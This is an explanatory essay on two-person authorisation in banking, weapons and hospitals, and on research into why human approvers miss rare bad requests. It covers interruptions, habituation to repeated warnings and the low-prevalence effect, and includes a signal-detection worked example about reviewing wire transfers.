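# Two-person authorisation and the limits of human attention

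## What two-person authorisation is and what it guards against

Two-person authorisation is a rule that two authorised people must agree to an action before it can happen. Banks, armed forces, hospitals and computer system administrators use versions of it, under names such as dual control, dual custody, two-person control, multi-party authorisation and the four-eyes principle. They mostly apply it to actions that are hard to undo and that one person could use to do serious harm.

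Large bank transfers are a common example. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *Best Practices for Sending Wire Transfers* (2022), advises public bodies to arrange with their bank that one employee initiates each wire and a second approves the release of the money. Suppose a clerk in a county finance office enters a payment of $400,000 to a building contractor. The bank holds the payment until the finance director has reviewed the payee, account number and amount and decided whether to release the money. Wires move almost at once and the county may be unable to reverse one, so the director's review is one of the last chances to catch an error before the county loses money.

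The clerk is the requester, the person or software that proposes an action. The director is the approver, the person whose consent the action needs. She can fail by releasing a payment she should have stopped. An approver's miss rate is the share of dangerous or mistaken requests that she lets through. She can also fail by rejecting or delaying a payment that should have gone ahead, which is called a false refusal.

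The choice of measure matters because a director can decide almost every request correctly and still approve many of the bad ones. If ten of a thousand requests are bad, a director who approves three of the ten and every good request decides 99.7 per cent of cases correctly, but has a miss rate of 30 per cent. A director who approves everything unread decides 99 per cent correctly, with a miss rate of 100 per cent. False refusals also do harm, sometimes more than a late payment to a contractor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in a security control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety or the environment depends on an immediate response.

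### Mistake and malice

The rule guards against both an honest mistake by one person, such as the clerk swapping two digits of the account number, and a deliberate act by one person, such as the clerk typing in his own account number. The two requests may look exactly alike on the director's screen, which is probably why people so often treat the dangers as one.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into mistakes or malice. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), written for business customers of the bank Citi, lists payment scams, stolen passwords, processing errors and internal fraud as the risks that a second approval reduces. Processing errors are mistakes and internal fraud is malice. A scam involves both, because a malicious criminal persuades an honest clerk to request a dishonest payment by mistake. When a criminal logs in with a stolen password, the clerk named on the request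 did not make it.

A design that stops mistakes may fail against malice because a thief can study the check and plan around it. If an office only encourages clerks to show unusual payments to a colleague, the custom will catch many typing errors, because honest clerks want their errors found, but a thief will skip it. If the office makes the check compulsory but lets the thief choose the checker, he can choose whoever reads least carefully or recruit an accomplice. To guard against malice, the system therefore has to enforce a second person's approval, and the requester should have no say in who gives it. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

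Simmons (1990) makes a similar distinction between machines and people in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, a cryptography paper from Sandia National Laboratories. Engineers guard against random device failures by adding redundant parts. A person's failure, however, "may be both deliberate and clandestine", so the usual safeguard is to require two or more knowledgeable people to agree before anything happens.

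The difference shows up in small details of a set-up. Wells Fargo (2023), in a checklist for customers, calls dual custody ineffective if both users work on the same device. This is right about intruders, since whoever controls the machine can act as both users, but a second person at the same computer can still spot a mistyped account number. Using separate machines gives only limited protection against intruders. Anderson (2020), in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, observes that taking over two clerks' computers is simpler than corrupting two clerks, particularly where a firm sets up all its computers the same way. A system administrator might not need to break in at all. He could create two fictitious users and have one approve the other's payment, and the log would record that two people had authorised it.

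Two-person authorisation can also guard against theft without catching mistakes. A modern safe-deposit box opens only with two keys, one held by the bank and one by the customer, which makes it hard for an employee to steal from it. The second key doesn't stop a customer from taking out the wrong share certificate. Pedersen's history for Sandia, *Two-Person Control* (2017), quotes an early twentieth-century court brief in which a safe-deposit company denied knowing who owned the securities in its boxes. The company's attendant had to be present and turn a key, but had no way of noticing a mistake.

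### The main forms

The most demanding form occupies two skilled people from start to finish. NIST's glossary entry *two-person control* describes continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". This covers both mistakes (incorrect procedures) and possible malice (unauthorised ones). A guard who cannot follow what the technician is doing therefore does not count as the second person.

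In a second form, two people must act together, and each holds something the other lacks, such as a metal key, half of a safe's combination or part of a code. In the famous example, two officers in a nuclear weapons crew turn keys in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. The PCI Security Standards Council's definition of *dual control*, written for the payment card industry, applies the same idea to cryptographic keys. No single person may be able to use a key, and its holders are equally responsible for protecting it. Often the order or customer's request comes from someone else, and both holders are approvers.

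Banks mostly use a sequential form, maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and another releases it. The county's wire transfer used this form. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), guidance from the US regulator of credit unions, adds a third role for institutions with enough staff: a reconciler, who compares the records afterwards. A small credit union may ask a board member to approve wires instead. Maker-checker demands little of the checker, who spends perhaps a minute on each request and can do so from another building. The checker also sees the request without preparation, usually in the middle of other work.

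An organisation that wants several signatures but cannot rely on any particular person being available can accept signatures from any few members of a larger group. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally and requires any three executives to cooperate on each one, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. This is less convenient than giving every executive a copy of the signing key, but much harder to misuse. Requiring all the executives to cooperate would be safer still, but the system would be hardly usable.

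Shamir's method enforces this by treating the signing key as a number D and choosing at random a curve of the form q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x². Each executive receives one point on the curve, the first q(1), the second q(2), and so on. Three points determine the curve, so any three executives can recover D, its value at x = 0. Two executives who pool their points learn nothing about the key, because for every possible value of D exactly one such curve passes through both points. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that the two points reveal no information about D. A threshold of k people needs a curve of degree k − 1.

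The threshold also determines how many people can block an action. In a group of n people of whom k must agree, n − k + 1 can stop any action by refusing, so with five executives and a threshold of three, any three can sign and any three can prevent it. The device counts points, though, and one person can hold several. Shamir suggests giving a vice-president two points and the president three, which lets the president sign alone. Simmons describes a stricter variant for a treaty between two countries, where two members of each national team must agree and extra signatures from one side cannot replace a missing one from the other.

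In the last form, the independent double check, the second person repeats the work. This form comes mainly from hospitals and pharmacies. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* defines it as two people checking separately, neither knowing the other's result, for example when a pharmacist recalculates a prescribed dose of chemotherapy. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* defines it in nearly the same way and contrasts it with the self-check, in which people check their own finished work before passing it on.

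Pedersen describes an equivalent in computer administration. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a system called ISE-T, short for "I See Everything Twice", in which two administrators each make the same change on separate copies of a machine. The change takes effect only if the two versions match. When the researchers asked users to plant a back door, a hidden way in, no two users planted the same one in the same place, and ISE-T detected them all. Two administrators who agreed on a back door beforehand would still get it through.

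All five forms require a second person's consent or work before a request takes effect. Anderson distinguishes this dual control from functional separation, where staff handle different parts of one transaction. For example, one clerk raises a purchase order, a storekeeper records the goods, and an accounts clerk checks the invoice against both before the payment goes out. A false invoice then won't match the records that other people made for their own purposes. Anderson thinks functional separation often matters more than dual control, because it divides knowledge as well as access. He reserves dual control for cases where fraud may be discovered late and be hard to recover from. For instance, a crook who corruptly obtains a bank guarantee can spend months emptying the loan account behind it before anyone raises the alarm.

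### Separation of privilege

The general principle behind these arrangements is known in computer security as separation of privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stated it in 1975 as one of eight design principles for protecting information. They held that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys to unlock it is more robust and flexible than one that needs a single key. An organisation can keep the two keys physically apart and put a different person, program or institution in charge of each. A single accident, deception or betrayal of trust is then not enough to open the lock.

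The argument depends on an unstated condition, that each key holder actually decides whether to turn the key. The lock opens when both keys turn, whether or not both people have made a decision. If the second person always turns their key when the first does, only the first is deciding, and the second won't catch anything the first misses.

The condition has failed in several ways. In 1855 a British railway company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks each, and kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Pedersen recounts how a thief got a wax impression of one key from an accomplice inside the company and made the other impression himself, from a key that an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. The copied keys opened both locks without anyone's consent. Half a century later a committee of American bankers complained of safe-deposit attendants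 who handled both keys, sometimes while the customer was out of sight. The committee blamed "extreme courtesy" in the attendants or laziness in the customers. Criminals can also coerce both keyholders. In Belfast in 2004, robbers threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials who both had keys to the vault, and left with £26.5 million.

Sometimes nobody checks that both people have consented. Anderson reports that after banks in California installed new processing equipment, they began to ignore customers' instructions to require two signatures on cheques. He also warns that staff will put only so much time and effort into security procedures, and that a control can become a ritual that people keep performing for years after they have forgotten its purpose.

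NIST comes closest to stating the condition. Its control on changes to computer systems, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, calls for two qualified people with the skill and expertise to determine whether a proposed change is correct, and makes both accountable for it. This addresses whether the approver is able to judge the request, but an expert can still approve a change without reading it.

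Kayhan recommends naming at least three possible approvers for each transaction, in case one is busy, on holiday or off sick. This works well enough for holidays and illness. But a busy approver can still release a $400,000 payment from her phone between two items of a meeting. The bank will record her consent exactly as it would have recorded a careful one, though her consent may be worth little as a check if she was busy with something else.

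## What an interruption does to the person asked to approve

A clerk chooses when to enter a wire transfer, but the finance director is asked to approve it when the clerk has finished, perhaps while she is halfway through checking next year's budget. For her, as for most approvers, the request is an interruption, because she breaks off one task to do another and intends to return to the first.

Suppose she has added up the spending of seven departments out of twelve, possibly with a subtotal in her head that she hasn't written down, when her phone shows a payment to a contractor waiting for release. While she looks at the payment, she has to remember the subtotal and her place in the list, which takes up memory she could use for the payment. She also has to work out who the contractor is, whether the work is finished, and which account the county paid last time. The clerk had most of this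 in front of him, but her phone shows only a name, an account number and an amount. If she neither remembers the old account number nor looks it up, she can't tell whether it has changed. She may approve the request just because it looks normal, so that she can get back to the budget before she forgets the subtotal. When she returns to it, she may skip a department or count one twice.

When a request to approve a payment interrupts someone working on a budget, she can make mistakes in the approval decision or in the budget after she returns to it. Psychologists have studied the return to the original task far more thoroughly than the decision made during the interruption, so much of what they know about interruptions applies only indirectly to approval.

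### Holding on to an unfinished task

Researchers often explain the effects of interruptions with the memory-for-goals model, set out in detail in Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for goals* (2002). The model treats a goal, meaning an intention to do some task, as an ordinary memory that fades like any other. Earlier theories tended to assume that people keep their goals in a stack, where the next goal is still intact when the one on top is finished. In the model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal at a given moment directs what the person does. Old goals fade gradually, so they continue to compete with newer ones. The "interference level" is the average activation of the strongest competitor. A goal above that level will usually direct what the person does, but activation fluctuates at random, so a competitor is sometimes more active.

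Switching to a new task therefore takes time, because the person has to strengthen the new goal until it rises above the clutter. If she strengthens it too much, it will intrude later, when she should be doing something else. To recover a goal she has set aside, she needs a cue that was there when she left the task and is still there when she comes back, such as a cursor on the seventh department.

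Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs and constantly set goals aside and return to them. The puzzle didn't involve approving anything, but the model suggests that the director may lose her place in the budget unless she rehearses it, and that rehearsing it keeps the budget active, so that it competes with the payment for her attention.

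Researchers usually measure how long people take to return to a task by the resumption lag, the time between a person's last action on the interrupting task and the first action on the old one. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023) investigates whether set-aside goals decay or people actively suppress them, so the mechanism is still in some dispute. In *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2007) found that people kept getting faster after that first action, over their first ten responses, or about 15 seconds. In an experiment by Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, people who had eight seconds' notice of an interruption prepared more and resumed sooner than people who had none, though the second group got faster with practice.

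### Errors after a few seconds away

Even a very short interruption can make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) taught 300 students a task with seven steps in a fixed order, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student said whether a character on the screen was underlined or in italics, and at R whether it was red or yellow. After L the sequence began again. Each step had its own pair of answer keys, so the researchers could tell from each keypress which step the student thought came next.

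About every six steps, a box replaced the task and the student had to type a few characters into it before carrying on. Two hundred students typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. These students did the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time on the first step after an interruption, against 1.8 per cent on later steps. The other 100 students typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task. They did the wrong step 4.3 per cent of the time on the first step after an interruption, against 2.0 per cent on later steps.

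The interruptions made students more likely to pick the wrong step, but those who picked the right one were no more likely than usual to answer it wrongly. Errors returned to their normal rate by the second step. After the shorter interruptions, students carried on without slowing down, sometimes from the wrong step.

If the director checks the payee, the account number and the amount in that order, and a colleague interrupts her after the first check, she may resume at the amount and release the payment without checking the account number. The experiment probably overstates this risk for anyone with a written checklist, because the students' screens didn't show their place in the sequence. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies, many with richer displays, mostly found that people resumed more slowly but made no more errors, perhaps because they could use the display to find their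 place.

Longer interruptions cause more mistakes. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing a Procedural Task* (2019), an experiment with 65 people, the rate of wrong steps was 22.3 per cent after long interruptions and 6.8 per cent after short ones. But people seem to adapt. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep tasks* (2026) reports that people interrupted more often made fewer wrong steps in interrupted tasks. Losing one's place does the most damage where the order of the steps matters, and some kinds of work don't suffer. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* describes people who were interrupted while gathering information for a choice and chose about as well as they would have otherwise.

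*Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of 98 volunteer nurses who prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medicine on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals. Observers recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity. The researchers then compared these observations with patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Each interruption was associated with a relative increase of 12.1 per cent in procedural failures and 12.7 per cent in clinical errors. A clinical error rate of 25 per cent, for example, would rise to about 28 per cent.

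In the raw counts, nurses made a clinical error in 25.3 per cent of doses without an interruption and in 38.9 per cent of doses with three. But the rate over all doses was 25.0 per cent, so doses with at least one interruption were, taken together, no more likely to contain a clinical error than doses with none. Any harm from interruptions was mainly in the doses that had several.

The study also cannot fully prove that interruptions caused the errors, because nobody assigned the interruptions at random. A complicated drug for a very sick patient takes longer to prepare, which gives colleagues more time to interrupt and the nurse more chances to make a mistake. Busy shifts could also lead to both more interruptions and more errors. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded. The UNRAVEL experiments make a causal explanation more believable because a computer decided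 when to interrupt, but typing letters into a box is very different from working on a ward.

### Decisions made during an interruption

All of these studies measured how well people did the task they were taken away from, which for the director is the budget. The approval is the interrupting task, and there is little evidence on how well people do interrupting tasks. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good*, wrote that no earlier research had examined how interference between two tasks affects the interrupting one.

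Their own first experiment used a task close to an approval. They taught 24 people which browser extension permissions were malicious, quizzing them until they got every answer right. The participants then lay in a brain scanner and accepted or rejected permission warnings, with about seven seconds for each. They gave the wrong response 22.9 per cent of the time when a warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, and 8.8 per cent of the time when it appeared just after they had finished with the code. The error rate for people with nothing else to do was 7.4 per cent. The scans showed less activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in recalling facts, when participants were holding a code. Those with the largest drop also tended to have the largest rise in errors. This fits the idea that they knew the rules but had trouble recalling them.

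The error rates combine malicious requests that people accepted with harmless ones they rejected, so they don't give a miss rate. The significance test also overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats all 432 answers in each condition as independent when they came from only 24 people, but a threefold difference is still hard to dismiss.

In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues showed 856 people online a message from the Chrome browser offering to remove unwanted software. Of those who saw it while waiting for a page to load, 22 per cent ignored it, compared with 87 per cent of those who saw it while copying a code they needed to get paid. At least 74 per cent ignored the message at each moment tested in the middle of a task, and fewer than half did at each moment tested between tasks. Ignoring an approval request is different from wrongly granting it, though. If the director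 ignores her phone, the county's money stays where it is, which is a false refusal. The people who responded in mid-task are a more worrying model for approvers, because they moved the mouse faster and more directly, which the researchers took as a sign of less thought.

Williams, Morgan and Joinson studied wrongful acceptance directly in *Press accept to update now* (2017). They gave 87 students nine-character strings of letters and numbers to remember, and sometimes interrupted them with a message urging a software update before they could write the string down. Some messages looked genuine, some imitated a real company but had errors such as a misspelling, and some named no source. Later the students saw the same messages in a questionnaire, with nothing to remember, and said whether they would normally accept each one.

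| Type of update | Accepted while interrupting the memory task | Accepted later, in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine-looking | 66% | 72% |
| Imitation with errors | 63% | 55% |
| No source named | 56% | 27% |

Only the change for updates with no source was statistically significant. During the memory task, the students were worse at telling the messages apart, but not much readier to accept everything. The gap in acceptance between genuine-looking and sourceless updates was 10 percentage points during the task and 45 points afterwards. Students who said they knew scammers' common techniques accepted fewer imitations in the questionnaire, but their knowledge made no significant difference during the memory task.

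The comparison has a serious weakness. Every student answered the questionnaire after already seeing the messages once, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. The questionnaire also asked them to explain each decision, which would make most people more suspicious. Two-thirds of the messages were suspect, but real approvers see far fewer bad requests, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

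*Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two more recent online experiments. People were worse at detecting fraudulent emails while also keeping another task in memory. Reminders improved their accuracy and reduced the effect of the second task. Together, these experiments give fairly good reason to think that people judge requests worse while holding something else in mind. It is not known how much worse a finance director or a nurse would do at their own work, because the participants were mostly students and online volunteers who had little to lose by a wrong answer.

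### Time pressure and requests at night

A deadline on the interrupted task can also make the decision worse. Leroy and Glomb (2018), in *Tasks Interrupted*, found that people who expected to return to their work under time pressure had trouble focusing on the interrupting task and did worse at it. They call the lingering thoughts about the first task "attention residue". Their remedy was to write a short note before switching, saying where the person had stopped and what to do next. In two laboratory studies with 66 and 44 students, the interrupting task was to review résumés as if hiring. According to the University of Washington's *Task interrupted: a plan for returning helps you move on* (2018), students who wrote the note made better decisions and remembered more of what they had read. The director might therefore judge the payment better if she first wrote down her subtotal, though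 nobody seems to have tested this with payments.

We can learn little from these experiments about the effect of a deadline on the approval itself. Jenkins and colleagues gave everyone about the same time to answer. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the update stayed on the screen until the student responded, yet students typically spent only five or six seconds on it. Presumably they hurried because they were about to forget the string. If so, giving an approver unlimited time would not be enough to make her use it.

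Suppose a request to approve an emergency change to a bank's payment system wakes the on-call manager at four in the morning. She will have sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* describes it as worst immediately after waking, and more severe when people wake between about three and five in the morning, from deep sleep, or after too little sleep. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* puts the usual recovery time at 15 to 30 minutes, though some studies have found effects lasting two hours. Sleep inertia impairs working memory, logical reasoning and visual search, among other abilities, and an approver needs all three to spot a wrong account number or a dangerous command.

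Evidence on actual decisions is sparser and mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which junior officers, woken early in the morning for a simulated crisis, made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group. Its own experiment found that waking people at night did not increase anchoring, the tendency to shift estimates towards a number they have just seen. Grogginess may therefore impair some kinds of judgement but not others. The on-call manager would do better to wait half an hour before deciding, but a request urgent enough to wake her may not allow the delay.

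## Why rare dangers are missed among routine requests

Suppose the finance director reviews a thousand wire transfers a year, and ten have something wrong. Even if she sets aside an hour for approvals, closes the budget and silences her phone, she may still release most of the ten.

Psychologists have described three effects that could lead an approver to miss a bad wire transfer. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over a single long spell of watching. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. These effects have different causes and respond to different treatment. A rest, for example, greatly reduces the vigilance decrement but should do little for the prevalence effect, because bad transfers are just as rare afterwards.

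### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay noticed fewer of them the longer they had been on watch. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened every two minutes or so. Some did this for two hours.

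The task was easy, but accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Most later studies with other tasks found that the decline ended within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. Warning people to be especially alert when an imaginary aircraft entered a danger zone had no effect. In another condition, volunteers improved sharply after receiving a single telephone message, an hour into the session, encouraging them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, attributes the improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement. The message both interrupted and encouraged the volunteers, so this condition alone can't show which caused the improvement.

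The pointer's skip was over in a second, whereas a wire stays on the director's screen until she deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, whose images stay in view until they move on. The vigilance decrement is therefore a bigger problem for a guard watching a row of cameras than for someone who approves a few requests a day. It could still affect the director if she cleared a month's wires in one sitting.

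### Repeated warnings

People can habituate to warnings quickly, even without a long watch. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further with each repetition.

Several of the same researchers then followed the effect over a working week. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and half changed in appearance. On average, the participants' eyes rested on 9.1 places per picture on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention only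 partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People in a scanner have no decision to make, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to visit what they believed was an independent app store. Each weekday they had to install and rank three apps from a list of ten. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had quizzed them on these rules. The students saw fewer than five permission messages a day.

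At the start, students refused 87 per cent of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, students whose messages always looked the same refused only 55 per cent, while those whose messages changed in appearance each time refused 76 per cent.

Rarity can't explain the decline, because more than a third of the messages listed a forbidden permission. Some of the decline may be because refusing an app meant having to find another, and because students who broke the rule would have noticed that nothing bad happened. But this was true of both groups, so the 21-point gap between them probably comes from seeing an identical message repeatedly.

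Vance and colleagues also describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialogue box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. This is worrying for the director, whose approval screen looks the same for every wire, even when somebody has changed the contractor's account number.

Habituation is rarely total, though. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which fraud warnings still made people take longer over mobile payments, especially when the risk was moderate. The extra time did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

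### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff ran a modified version of the experiment. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer, and the other ten could not.

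| Pictures containing a tool | Miss rate, no corrections allowed | Miss rate, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people who had a correction key missed 27 per cent of the rarest tools before they made any corrections. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often see a rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. If a wire transfer leaves the moment the director releases it, she cannot correct a mistake, just as the people without a correction key could not.

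The experiment doesn't show that a chance to correct mistakes eliminates the effect. Misses still rose from 4 to 10 per cent, and with ten people in each group the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference of that size. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

People can miss a much larger share of targets when those targets are very rare. In *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game, players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

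General tiredness or boredom can't be the whole explanation, because either should make people miss more common targets as well as more rare ones. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two targets during the same session and missed the rarer one more often.

### Why a sensible approver lets most dangers through

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, explains how rarity alone can cause misses. In this theory, an observer receives noisy evidence and reports a danger only when the evidence passes a threshold. The observer can therefore miss a danger because she can't tell it from harmless things, or because she can but demands strong evidence before reporting it.

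Suppose each wire has a score for how suspicious it looks to the director. Good wires average 0 and bad ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so some good wires look odd and some bad ones look normal. She rejects any wire that scores above her threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2.

The best threshold depends on p, the share of wires that are bad. If good and bad wires were equally common, a wire with a score of x would be e^(2x − 2) times as likely to be bad as good. To allow for rarity, she multiplies this by p/(1 − p), the odds that a wire is bad before she has looked at it. If a miss and a false refusal cost the same, she should reject the wire when the result is greater than 1, which happens when x is above

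1 + ln((1 − p)/p)/2.

When half the wires are bad, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1, halfway between the average scores of good and bad wires. She then misses about 16 per cent of the bad wires. When one wire in a hundred is bad, the best threshold rises to about 3.3, well above the average score of a bad wire, and she misses about 90 per cent of them. Her eyesight and effort are the same in both cases, but a wire that looks quite suspicious is now more likely to be an odd-looking good one because there are so many good ones.

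If a miss is C times as bad as a false refusal, she should divide (1 − p)/p by C before taking the logarithm. When one wire in a hundred is bad, C = 99 exactly cancels the effect of that rarity, and the best threshold returns to 1.

| Share of wires that are bad | Cost of a miss, relative to a false refusal | Best threshold | Miss rate | Good wires refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
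| 1% | Equal | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 2.1 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

If approving a bad wire is no worse than refusing a good one, careful review is hardly worth the director's time. If ten of a thousand wires were bad, she would make ten errors by approving everything unread, and about 9.5 on average with the best possible threshold. With a threshold of 1 she would catch eight or nine of the bad wires instead of one, but she would also refuse about 157 good ones, so roughly 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistaken.

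An approver who almost always says yes may therefore be responding sensibly to the requests she gets. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, but it isn't evidence that the check works either. This applies both to wire transfers and to the actions of an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by doing things such as running commands.

A sensible choice for the director may also be bad for the county. Losing $400,000 is probably more than 99 times as bad as paying a contractor a day late, and if so, the county would want her to refuse far more wires than she does. But the contractor complains to her the same afternoon, while a fraud may come to light months later or never. If she weighs the errors by the trouble they cause her, she will set her threshold for refusing a wire too high for the county, without being lazy or irrational.

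### How well the theory fits

People seem to raise their thresholds when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that correct detections and false alarms both fall, as the theory predicts, and that people are quicker to answer "absent". They also look at fewer objects in each picture. In the worked example the director always gets the same evidence, but real searchers gather less when they expect to find nothing, so rarity can cause more misses than a higher threshold alone would.

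The theory may explain much of the vigilance decrement too. The National Academies' chapter suggests that people become more reluctant to report a signal as they learn how rare signals are. Researchers have disputed this since 1963, when one pair of experimenters found that people's threshold for reporting a signal became stricter over time and another pair found a loss of sensitivity. A review of 42 studies by See and colleagues in 1995 found that sensitivity declined in a wide range of tasks. However, *The vigilance decrement* describes an argument by Thomson and colleagues that many modern tasks produce too few false alarms to distinguish the two explanations. A false-alarm rate close to zero can't fall much further, so a stricter threshold shows up only as fewer detections and looks like a loss of sensitivity. In their experiment, people watched for the names of four-legged animals. When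 the list included creatures without four legs, which are easier to report by mistake, the researchers could measure false alarms properly and found a stricter threshold but no loss of sensitivity.

People seem to adjust to the stakes less than the theory recommends. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but that rarity influenced them more than reward did when the two conflicted. Telling the director that a bad wire is 99 times as serious as a late one might therefore lower her threshold, but probably not all the way to 1.

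A recent experiment challenges the idea that the prevalence effect is mainly about thresholds. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for the whole effect.

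One reason for caution is that people searching for the rarer target reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a T, but not clearly more after displays without one. They couldn't have known which kind of display was coming, so their minds should have wandered about equally before both. Perhaps finding a T made people more likely to say they had been concentrating, in which case some of the reported wandering was a result of missing the target, not the cause. The study still gives good reason to doubt that people miss rare targets only because they have calmly weighed the odds.

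### The limits of telling people to be careful

Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers to imagine that they were working in airport security, where they must not miss anything dangerous. They warned the volunteers that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. Volunteers who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31 per cent of the rarest tools.

As the worked example suggests, a memo asking the director to be more careful doesn't make bad wires more common or make them look different from good ones. If she becomes more suspicious, she will hold up dozens of good payments for every one or two bad ones she stops, and her colleagues will soon ask her to be less strict. Looking harder at each request may help, but only if the screen shows some sign that a payment is bad.

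Better evidence would help much more. If the screen showed the contractor's previous account number beside the new one, bad wires might score 4 on average instead of 2. With bad wires still at one in a hundred and both errors still equally serious, the best threshold would then be about 3.1. The miss rate would fall from 90 per cent to 20, and she would refuse fewer than one good wire in a thousand.

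Changing how often people see a target can also help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only attempt that raised detection of rare targets added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. Planting test cases among real requests follows similar reasoning.

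### Professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers with little at stake. Radiologists have years of training and know that a missed tumour can kill, so they might do better. Fleck and Mitroff cite some evidence for this, a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers of medical images detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that radiologists avoid the problem because they take 30 to 90 seconds over an image, whereas the volunteers in their own study took less than three.

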